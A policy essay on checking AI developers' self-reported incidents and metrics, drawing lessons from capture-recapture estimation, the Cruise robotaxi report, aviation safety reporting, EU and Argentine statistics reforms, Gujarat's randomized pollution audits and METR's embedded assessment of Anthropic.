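Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in a year, and an outside group compiles its own list of 30. Twelve incidents appear on both lists. The developer has therefore reported 12 of the 30 incidents that outsiders found, or 40 percent. If it reported the same share of all incidents, its 40 reports are 40 percent of the total, so there were 100. The general formula is

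N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents on both. Together the lists contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so the estimate implies that 42 more are on neither.

With lists this short, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of roughly 65 to 130 incidents, even if the rest of the method is sound.

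The assumption most likely to fail is independence, meaning that an incident's appearance on one list doesn't change its chance of appearing on the other. Large and public incidents are easier for everyone to find, and a developer has more reason to report an incident that journalists already know about. The next table shows how the same two lists could arise if there were really 200 incidents, 50 conspicuous and 150 obscure.

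| Kind of incident | Actual number | Developer reports | Outsiders find | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 28 | 20 | 11.2 |
| Obscure | 150 | 12 | 10 | 0.8 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

Within each row the lists are independent. For conspicuous incidents, for example, the developer reports 56 percent of the 20 that outsiders find, so 11.2 are on both lists. But the totals are again 40 reported by the developer, 30 found by outsiders and 12 on both lists, so the formula still gives 100. The real reporting rate is 20 percent, half the 40 percent that the calculation suggests. When the same incidents tend to appear on both lists, the estimate of the total is too low and the developer looks more forthcoming than it is.

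The estimate can also be too high if outside researchers concentrate on incidents that the developer hasn't disclosed, because fewer will then appear on both lists. An overlap of 6 would give an estimate of 200 incidents and a reporting rate of 20 percent, even if there were only 100.

Separating the incidents by severity and applying the formula to each row of the table would give the right answer. But the two lists share fewer than one obscure incident on average, and if they share none, the formula can't give an estimate. A third list would also help, because an analyst could then test whether some pairs of lists overlap more than chance would explain.

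Clerical problems matter just as much with numbers this small. If the analyst fails to match three of the 12 incidents that appear on both lists, the overlap falls to 9 and the estimate rises to 133. If 10 of the outsiders' 30 incidents don't meet the legal definition, and none of those 10 is on the developer's list, the calculation should use 20 instead of 30. The estimate is then 67 and the reporting rate 60 percent. A developer accused of hiding incidents would be right to ask which definition the outsiders used.

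For these reasons, the result is better used as grounds for an investigation than as a trigger metric. If 12 out of 30 incidents overlap, the regulator can ask the developer about the other 18, and the answers will be more informative than the estimate of 100.

### Where a second list could come from

California's Office of Emergency Services is in a good position to try this because it must accept reports from both developers and the public (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models large developers*). Illinois must also provide a channel for public reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting adverse events before SB 53 or the Illinois law passed.

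Victims can be quick to report. Hugging Face announced its breach on July 16, days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. But people can see the effects of an incident without knowing that an AI caused it. A police officer who gets a false tip or a visa clerk who gets a strange application has no obvious reason to suspect a language model. Such incidents will be missing from the outside list unless the developer tells the people affected, in which case the two lists are no longer independent.

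Cloud providers could fill part of the gap, because they can notice machines contacting unusual addresses or sending out large amounts of data. However, the three state laws require only developers to report incidents. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to making it easy for users and companies that build on their models to send them information about serious incidents. This improves the developer's own list of incidents but doesn't give the regulator a separate one. A cloud provider's direct report to the regulator would be more useful, though a provider that has invested in the developer may be slow to send it.

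Employees often know the most, and they can report things that leave no trace outside the company. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who warn the authorities, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who maintains a computing cluster and sees an agent copying files may not qualify, and contractors don't. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

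California's general employment law protects a wider group of workers who report a suspected violation of the law. But a company that keeps quiet about an incident like the Hugging Face attack may have broken no reporting rule, so a narrow definition of an incident also narrows the protection for an employee who exposes it. As of August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them.

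### Cruise and the cost of leaving something out

A company's report can be incomplete even when many of its employees know what happened. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

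The next day Cruise met with officials and sent the federal road safety regulator a report that described the collision but left out the dragging. According to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, already knew about the dragging. Cruise staff tried to show officials a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and the staff didn't describe what the officials might have missed. The investigators blamed bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and they didn't find that leaders had set out to deceive. The firm had some reason to be generous to its client, but its account is still quite damaging.

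California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The fines came later:

| Authority | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
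| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 |

In the Justice Department case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, it cut about a quarter of its staff the next month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service a year after that. General Motors cited competition and the cost of expanding, so the omission can't explain all of this. Still, a human driver had started the accident, and a candid report would probably have done Cruise much less harm.

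The case supports punishing failures to report, but this crash happened on a city street, in front of witnesses and cameras, and several agencies were investigating it. The threat of punishment is much weaker when the only evidence of an incident is in the developer's own logs.

### What the federal inquiries seek

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel companies to hand over those logs. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make executives testify and to send demands to other AI organizations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*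 reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas. The inquiry had begun that summer.

Asking for incident records and marketing together lets the FTC compare what a company knew with what it told customers, whether or not an event met California's definition. But the FTC's case would rest on whether the company harmed or misled consumers, so an alarming incident inside a laboratory could still fall outside its authority. California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI over its models' behavior, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports.

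The White House has taken a broader and vaguer approach. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents, the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement didn't explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The statement also doesn't define an incident. Read literally, it could cover all of the tens of thousands of events under investigation, and if a company reported them all, the serious ones would be hard to find.

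Anthropic's experience also shows a difficulty with relying on punishment, which can discourage reporting. The company found the incidents itself and told the government, which publicly called them an "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of its systems. The affected agencies and the public had a right to know. But an employee at another company who finds a similar event in old logs now knows that reporting it may lead to a similar public accusation.

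### Protection for people who report

Aviation regulators faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

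The Federal Aviation Administration started a safety reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The program, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has since received more than two million reports.

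Reporting gives pilots limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have had another in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes, or cases that show the pilot was unqualified. The FAA can also act on evidence from other sources, such as radar, so it can still penalize a pilot who reports a deliberate violation.

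This produces a lot of information, but the number of reports doesn't measure how safe flying is. NASA warns users that reporting is voluntary, so the data can't show how common a problem is. Ten reports about a confusing runway sign show that at least some pilots found it confusing, but not whether 15 or 1,500 did.

A similar program for AI would have a harder time keeping reports anonymous. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, but only a few companies train frontier models, so an engineer could often guess which company an anonymous report described. Developers already have a narrower arrangement. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of an industry body share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and advances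 in capability related to national security and public safety risks.

Punishing concealment seems to suit incidents that cause serious harm, while protecting reports seems to suit near misses. When someone has been seriously harmed, outsiders will often know that something happened, so a regulator has a fair chance of catching a company that conceals it. The public also has a strong claim to a full account. Nobody outside a company may ever learn of its near misses, so it can safely ignore the threat of punishment and will report few of them. The regulator loses little by protecting those reports, since it would probably never have learned of the near misses without them.

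A company may investigate a near miss and discover that somebody was hurt. The aviation rules suggest that a developer could keep its protection for the original mistake if it reported promptly, but lose it for anything deliberate and for any later attempt to hide the harm. Protection for the company also shouldn't replace protection for the employee, since the company may decide not to report.

Regulators would need to keep protected reports out of any count that triggers legal duties. If ten near misses triggered an audit, a company that had found nine would have a reason to stop looking for more. The Ziosi report for the Carnegie Endowment argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and must decide how to sort it. The state could begin by counting serious incidents under a wider definition than its current one and using near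 misses only to work out what went wrong.

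## What restored trust in official statistics

The EU relies on national governments to report their own deficits, much as AI laws rely on developers to report their own metrics. It has reformed this system twice. The first reforms came after Greece revised its deficit figures in 2004, and they failed within five years. The second reforms began in 2010 and have held up better.

### The code that came first

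After the 2004 revisions, EU finance ministers asked for minimum standards of independence, integrity and accountability for statistical offices. The main result was the European Statistics Code of Practice of 2005, which went further than earlier international rules. Its first principle is professional independence, for which it now lists eight criteria. Georgiou notes in *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it* that the principles for official statistics the United Nations adopted in 1994 don't mention professional independence, and that countries assess their own compliance with them in a survey held every ten years.

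The code was self-regulatory, and it didn't stop officials in Athens from falsifying the interest figure in 2009. One reason is that Europe's statistical rules applied only to bodies that governments had named as statistical authorities. Greece had named its statistical service and its central bank but not the General Accounting Office, which supplied much of the data and was where the falsification took place.

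Eurostat also had weak powers of inspection. In 2005, the European Commission asked for in-depth visits to every member state and a general right to the information it needed. The governments in the Council agreed to much less, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)53* (2010). Eurostat could make special visits only where it had already found substantial problems, and it had to stay within "the purely statistical domain", so it couldn't investigate who gave orders to whom.

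Greece was the only country that received these visits. It agreed to a detailed action plan in 2006, and the European Commission closed its legal case against Greece in 2007. In its 2010 report, the Commission admitted that even full compliance with the plan would not have prevented the deliberate misreporting, because the plan dealt only with statistical technique. It also conceded that the stronger powers it had wanted in 2005 would have reduced the risk but not removed it.

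The EU had also set up an outside board to monitor the code. The board started work in March 2009, about a month before the false figure reached Eurostat, so the Greek case provides little evidence about whether such boards are useful.

### Access to the accounts

In July 2010, Eurostat got most of the powers the Commission had asked for five years earlier. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 679/2010* (2010), it makes regular "dialogue visits" to every member state to review figures and methods. If it finds significant problems, it can make a "methodological visit". It then has the right to see the accounts of any government body, including local authorities and social security funds, and the detailed records behind them. It can also question any service that helps produce the accounts, and experts from other countries can assist.

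The regulation lists signs that could justify such a visit. One is a persistent, unexplained gap between a country's deficit and the growth of its debt. If a government reports a deficit of 5 billion euros and its debt rises by 12 billion, the other 7 billion needs an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, such as a loan to a public company, or it may be unrecorded spending. Other signs include large revisions without a clear reason, a sudden change of method and a failure to send requested information.

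Eurostat can see all of these before it examines any accounts, which makes them practical triggers for an inspection. But a government whose false figures are consistent with one another may never set off any of them.

Greece replaced its statistical service in the same year. The new authority, ELSTAT, answers to parliament instead of the finance ministry, and Georgiou came from the IMF to run it. The 2009 deficit was revised upward for the last time that November, partly because statisticians counted several loss-making public companies as part of the government, which they could do properly only with access to those companies' accounts.

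The Commission had also found that Greek offices sometimes gave one another figures by phone, with no written record and no clearly responsible official. It recommended that whoever supplies a raw figure certify and sign it. A signed figure can still be wrong, but the signature makes it much harder for an office to say, as the General Accounting Office did in 2009, that it can't explain how a wrong number got into the tables.

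Eurostat concluded that the quality of fiscal reporting was still improving in 2019, according to a summary on Parltrack, a site that tracks EU legislation. This is modest evidence, because Eurostat was partly judging its own supervision and had accepted Greek figures before 2009 that turned out to be wrong.

### Fines for false figures

Since December 2011, under Regulation 1173/2011, the Council has been able to fine a euro-area country that misrepresents its deficit or debt, either intentionally or through serious negligence. The maximum is 0.2 percent of GDP. The calculation starts at 5 percent of the misreported amount, and the Commission then adjusts it for things like intent and cooperation. By 2018, the Council had imposed two fines:

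| | Spain | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the error | Valencia region | State of Salzburg |
| Missing item | Health spending | Debt |
| Amount misreported | €1,893 million | €1,192 million |
| Starting figure (5 percent) | €94.65 million | €59.6 million |
| Fine | €18.93 million | €26.82 million |
| Year of the fine | 2015 | 2018 |

Spain's fine was only 1 percent of the amount misreported, and Austria's was 2.25 percent. The legal maximum for Spain's fine was about 2 billion euros. Spain challenged its fine in the EU's Court of Justice and lost in 2017.

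In both cases, a regional government produced the false figures and the national government had to pay. This gives national governments a reason to watch the bodies that supply their data, which was the weak point in Greece. Austria's national statistical office knew of possible misreporting in December 2012 but did not tell Eurostat until October 2013. A rule that punished only deliberate falsification would probably have missed much of this.

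It is hard to tell whether the fines deter anyone. The Council fined Spain more than three years after the false report, and Austria about five years after the problem came to light. Two fines in the first six and a half years could mean that governments had become more honest, or that Eurostat rarely caught misreporting.

### Argentina starts again

Argentina had no equivalent of Eurostat overseeing its statistics, but as a member of the IMF it had to supply accurate data. In February 2013, the IMF censured Argentina for failing to do so, its first censure of any member. The censure carried no fine. It could eventually have led to a loss of borrowing or voting rights, but Argentina wasn't borrowing from the fund at the time.

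The censure seems to have had some effect. In early 2014, the same government introduced a new national price index, which first put monthly inflation at 3.7 percent in January, far above what the old index had usually shown. But the gap between official and private estimates soon reopened. Official inflation for 2014 was 23.9 percent, while an average of private estimates published by opposition members of Congress was 38.5 percent.

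Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and appointed Jorge Todesca to run the statistics institute. The previous government had fined Todesca's consultancy, among others, for publishing its own inflation estimates. Graciela Bevacqua, whom the government had removed in 2007, returned to a senior post. The new leadership stopped publishing the price index, declared a statistical emergency, and referred people to the indexes of the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis in the meantime. It also warned users to treat the institute's figures from 2007 to 2015 with caution.

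Even honest reformers disagreed about how long the rebuilding should take. Bevacqua wanted more time than the government would accept, and left in February 2016. In June the institute published a new index for greater Buenos Aires, which showed inflation of 4.2 percent for May alone. The figure was embarrassing for the new government, and probably easier to believe for that reason. The IMF lifted its censure in November 2016.

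The old government had pressured private and provincial statisticians but had not eliminated every rival index, so Argentina could use the surviving ones while it had no credible national figure. A country with only one source of inflation data would have had to choose between a discredited index and none.

### The working parts of independence

In 2015, the EU moved much of its voluntary code into binding law. The head of each national statistical office now has sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases. Governments must appoint these officials on professional criteria and may not dismiss them for reasons that compromise their independence. Statistical offices also have a right to use government records promptly and free of charge, so a ministry can't withhold unwelcome data by charging for it or delaying.

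**Appointment.** In Greece, an international committee of experts recommends the head of the statistics agency, ELSTAT, and the minister makes the appointment. The current president, Athanassios Katsis, took office this way in May 2026. This process makes it harder for a minister to install a loyalist, as Argentina's government did in 2007. It can be slow, though, and ELSTAT had only an acting president for about five months before Katsis arrived.

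The United States has much weaker rules. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term, but the president can legally end it early. On August 1, 2025, the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump called the figures rigged, without giving evidence, and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The International Statistical Institute, a professional association, issued a statement on the dismissal three days later.

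The bureau's deputy commissioner took over, and the bureau kept reporting weak job numbers. In September, it reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised its June figure to a loss of 13,000. Trump had nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had criticized the bureau, but the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. In January 2026, Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau itself.

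Those September figures suggest that firing the commissioner doesn't automatically change the numbers. Career staff prepare the jobs report using published methods, and the commissioner normally sees the estimates only once they are finished. In Argentina, by contrast, the government replaced the person who ran the price index. The commissioner's dismissal may still do damage that can't be seen in a few monthly reports, for example if staff become reluctant to make large revisions.

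**Control of methods.** Georgiou's case shows the risk of leaving the law unclear about who controls statistical methods. In November 2010, he sent the corrected Greek figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. Greek prosecutors treated this as a breach of duty. But *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa 2025) points out that the European code gives the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility" for compiling and publishing the data.

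They also accused him of inflating the deficit and so forcing Greece to seek a bailout, with alleged damages of 171 billion euros. The Economist's *Significant figure* reports that courts acquitted him several times on both charges, but other courts annulled the acquittals. In 2017, a court convicted him over the missing vote and gave him a suspended two-year sentence, which became final the next year. A separate court found him liable for "simple slander", an offense that in Greece could include making true statements that damage someone's reputation.

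In March 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial on the breach-of-duty charge, because Greece's Supreme Court had not explained why it refused to ask the EU's Court of Justice about the relevant European rules. The Supreme Court annulled the slander decision in May. The Greek government challenged the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in June and dropped the challenge in July, according to Amstat News' *Greek Government Withdraws Challenge, Removing Obstacle for Georgiou* (2023).

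The Supreme Court later agreed to reopen the remaining case, and the ISI (2025) welcomed the decision. The court annulled the conviction in 2026, as bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that September. The legal battle lasted about 15 years, three times as long as Georgiou's term in office. The 2015 law gave "sole responsibility" a firmer legal basis, but he had already sent the figures by then.

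If a statistical office publishes its release calendar months in advance, a minister can't quietly hold back a bad figure until after an election, because people would notice it was missing. The calendar is less useful if the minister sees the figure first. In the United States, the president can receive the jobs figures the evening before publication. In June 2018, about an hour before a strong jobs report came out, Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to it, and bond markets moved.

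The European code still permits some early access, which Georgiou attributes to seemingly political reasons. Britain's statistics office ended the practice for its own figures in July 2017. The economist Alexander Kurov and colleagues found that British markets had often started to move in the right direction shortly before releases, and that this stopped after the change. Their work is about leaks, so it doesn't show whether early access led anyone to alter a figure. But the result is easier to interpret than most because Britain changed this one rule without overhauling the whole statistical system.

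**Published revisions.** Honest offices routinely revise their figures because some employers and public bodies report late. If an office publishes the size and cause of every revision, users can tell whether the latest one is unusual. This protects statisticians as well as the public. An American president can still call a revision of 258,000 jobs suspicious, but anyone can compare it with past revisions and read how the Bureau of Labor Statistics makes them.

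### Telling the reforms apart

Greece got a new government, a new statistical authority and foreign inspectors within about a year, while its creditors were demanding accurate data. Argentina changed its president and the leadership of its statistics institute at almost the same time. Because these changes coincided, comparing the figures before and after can't show how much each one contributed to restoring trust.

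From 2005 to 2009, Greece had a code of practice, repeated visits and a formal action plan, but Eurostat had no right to examine the source accounts. Those measures may have limited the misreporting, but they weren't enough to stop it.

Argentina's index improved somewhat after the censure, while the same government was in power, and became credible only after that government left office. Outside pressure therefore seems to have helped, but less than the change of leadership. We can't tell from Argentina's experience whether good rules would have restrained the old government, because it never had to work under them. A law alone might not have been enough, since Argentine law already protected the price data that Moreno demanded from Bevacqua's team in 2006.

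Access to source records has the best evidence. In Greece, inspectors could point to particular items that they had been unable to check before. The case for rules on dismissal rests more on common sense than on measurement. Ministers can obviously put pressure on a statistician they can fire, but no case here shows what happens when a country changes only its dismissal rules.

### From statistical offices to AI developers

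In EU deficit reporting, government bodies keep the accounts, a national statistical office compiles the figures, and Eurostat checks them. For most AI metrics, the developer both keeps the records and compiles the figures. A law modelled on those that protect statistical offices from the government would have little effect here, because no separate body compiles the figures.

A price index draws on thousands of shops, few of which have a stake in the result. If one shopkeeper reports a false price, the index barely moves. A model's compute total comes from a single company, which may face new legal duties if the total is too high, and there are no other reports to average out a false figure.

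Statistical offices get honest answers partly by promising secrecy. Argentina's statistics law, for example, forbids the statistics institute from passing an individual's or company's answers to other authorities, even courts. A regulator can't promise a developer the same secrecy for a trigger metric, because it collects the number to decide whether that developer has extra duties. It could offer secrecy only for information that doesn't trigger duties, such as reports of near misses.

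Many of the other safeguards would still work:

| Safeguard in official statistics | Possible counterpart in AI | Needs a new institution? |
|---|---|---|
| Every government reports, whatever its deficit | Every large developer reports its compute, even if it is below the threshold | No |
| Inspectors can see source accounts | Regulators can see job logs, bills and test records | No, but regulators need technical staff |
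| Suppliers of raw figures sign them | Named engineers and cloud providers certify their records | No |
| Fixed dates and published revisions | Reports on set dates, with every later correction explained | No |
| Fines cover serious negligence | Penalties for careless totals as well as false ones | No |
| The statistician controls the methods | An independent office sets the rules for counting and testing | Yes |
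| Rules limit dismissal | The same protection for the head of that office | Yes |

The top row may be the easiest improvement to make. Every EU government has to report its deficit or surplus, so none can avoid scrutiny by deciding for itself that its deficit is under 3 percent. A developer can avoid scrutiny by deciding that it is under a compute threshold. If every company with a large number of chips had to report its total compute and explain how it calculated the figure, a regulator could at least see which companies were just under the threshold, such as those reporting 9.5 × 10^25 operations when the threshold is 10^26.

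The rules for methodological visits would also work fairly well for AI metrics. A regulator could publish a list of signs that justify a full inspection, such as a large gap between the chip-hours a developer bought and the number its logs show, or a change of counting method just before a model would have crossed the threshold. Developers would know in advance what could lead to an inspection, and honest ones could prepare an explanation.

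Independence is much harder to copy inside a company. A law could require each developer to name one person solely responsible for its figures and forbid the company to fire that person for doing the job. EU data protection law already gives similar protection to the data protection officers that many companies must appoint. But the developer would still pay the salary of the person responsible for its figures, and might also give them a large block of its shares. They might resist a blatant order to change a total but still be inclined to choose the permitted method that gives the lowest one.

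A public measurement office would avoid that conflict. Developers would supply the records, and the office would calculate the compute totals, choose the test conditions and publish any revisions. It wouldn't need to repeat every calculation, just as national statistical offices decide how hospital debts count without doing every hospital's bookkeeping.

The office would need protection from politicians as well as from developers. A government might want the country's leading AI company to stay below a threshold, or a company it dislikes to exceed it. The EU has a possible model in Eurostat. It is part of the Commission, but its director-general has sole responsibility for statistical methods. The EU AI Office is also part of the Commission, but the AI Act gives its head no comparable guarantee.

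Georgiou's experience suggests that this protection should continue after an official leaves office. Correcting a developer's past totals could expose the company to years of penalties and lawsuits, and the company could afford to sue the officials responsible. If they followed the published methods in good faith, the state should pay for their defense.

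## Who audits, who pays and what auditors may see

Until there is a public measurement office, AI developers will mostly choose the outside auditors who check their figures, and will often pay them too. Factories in Gujarat, India, also chose and paid their own pollution auditors until four economists, working with the state regulator, tried a different arrangement for half of the factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

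Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, the system had serious safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing an inaccurate report.

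In practice, plants shopped around for cheap audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which for most of them was less than a proper audit would have cost. Some auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

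The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. In each region, the researchers picked half the plants at random for a new arrangement:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20 percent chance of a repeat.
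4. From the start of the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat ones.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the same agencies also repeated readings at a random sample of these plants, which let the researchers measure how much the plants' auditors were lying.

Under the old arrangement, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a drop of about 80 percent.

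The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out. Their average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move the median plant to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which fits with the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new scheme. So the improvement doesn't seem to have come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

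The experiment can't show which change caused the 80 percent drop, because every plant in the new scheme got all the changes together. Random assignment of auditors stopped plants from firing an auditor for an unfavorable report. The higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator took away their certificates, and the repeat visits made it riskier to report a false reading. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year, but it doesn't come from the randomized comparison. A legislature that copied only the central pool would have no good reason to expect the same drop.

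### From factories to AI developers

Illinois will require audits from 2028, and each company will hire its own auditor, much as in Gujarat's old system. Under that system, 29 percent of audits contained false passes, even though Gujarat already had certification and rotation, the usual proposals for keeping such auditors honest.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and AI differs in at least two relevant ways. First, there are few companies to audit. If there were five frontier audits a year and a regulator repeated each with a probability of 20 percent, it would repeat none in about one year out of three (0.8^5 is 0.33). The regulator would do better to repeat part of every audit, for example by having a second team rerun some of the benchmarks or draw its own sample of jobs from the compute logs. Second, an auditor may have to give an opinion on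 whether a company's safeguards are adequate. That is much harder to repeat, since two competent people can read the same evidence and disagree.

The other difference is what the auditor stands to lose, which in Gujarat was the fee. Some of the best-known AI evaluators don't take a fee from the developer, but they can't do their work unless the developer gives them access.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

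METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, took an unusually deep look inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It published the results on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyze data.

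*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but never asked to try the models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but it provided more than METR had expected.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the main estimate was 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth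 in training compute didn't explain it.

An outsider was useful partly because the company's own impressions were unreliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run.

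### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

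Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than embarrassment, because an estimate of how much each research method contributed would probably help a competitor, and anyone who wants AI development to slow down should be reluctant to publish it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

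The right to disclose redactions lets readers tell a report with little evidence behind it from one whose evidence the company had removed. But it doesn't let them check the conclusion, so if METR had misread an internal chart, no outsider could find the mistake.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's private and public statements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording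 was accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2, much like describing a compute total of 9.9 × 10^25 only as below 10^26. Only someone who had read both versions could have objected to it.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. California can enforce the thresholds that a large developer publishes in its safety framework, so a similar disagreement about one of those thresholds could have legal consequences.

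Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned review of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed compute allocation as one of its three measurements and promised that outside evaluators would monitor metrics like these. The reason may be ordinary, such as a shortage of time. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company can cancel a check, and the evaluator can only report the cancellation.

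### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has since offered outsiders better terms. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training instead of testing it only when it is finished.

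Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the first METR team had started. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The rest of METR is walled off from their work. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture.

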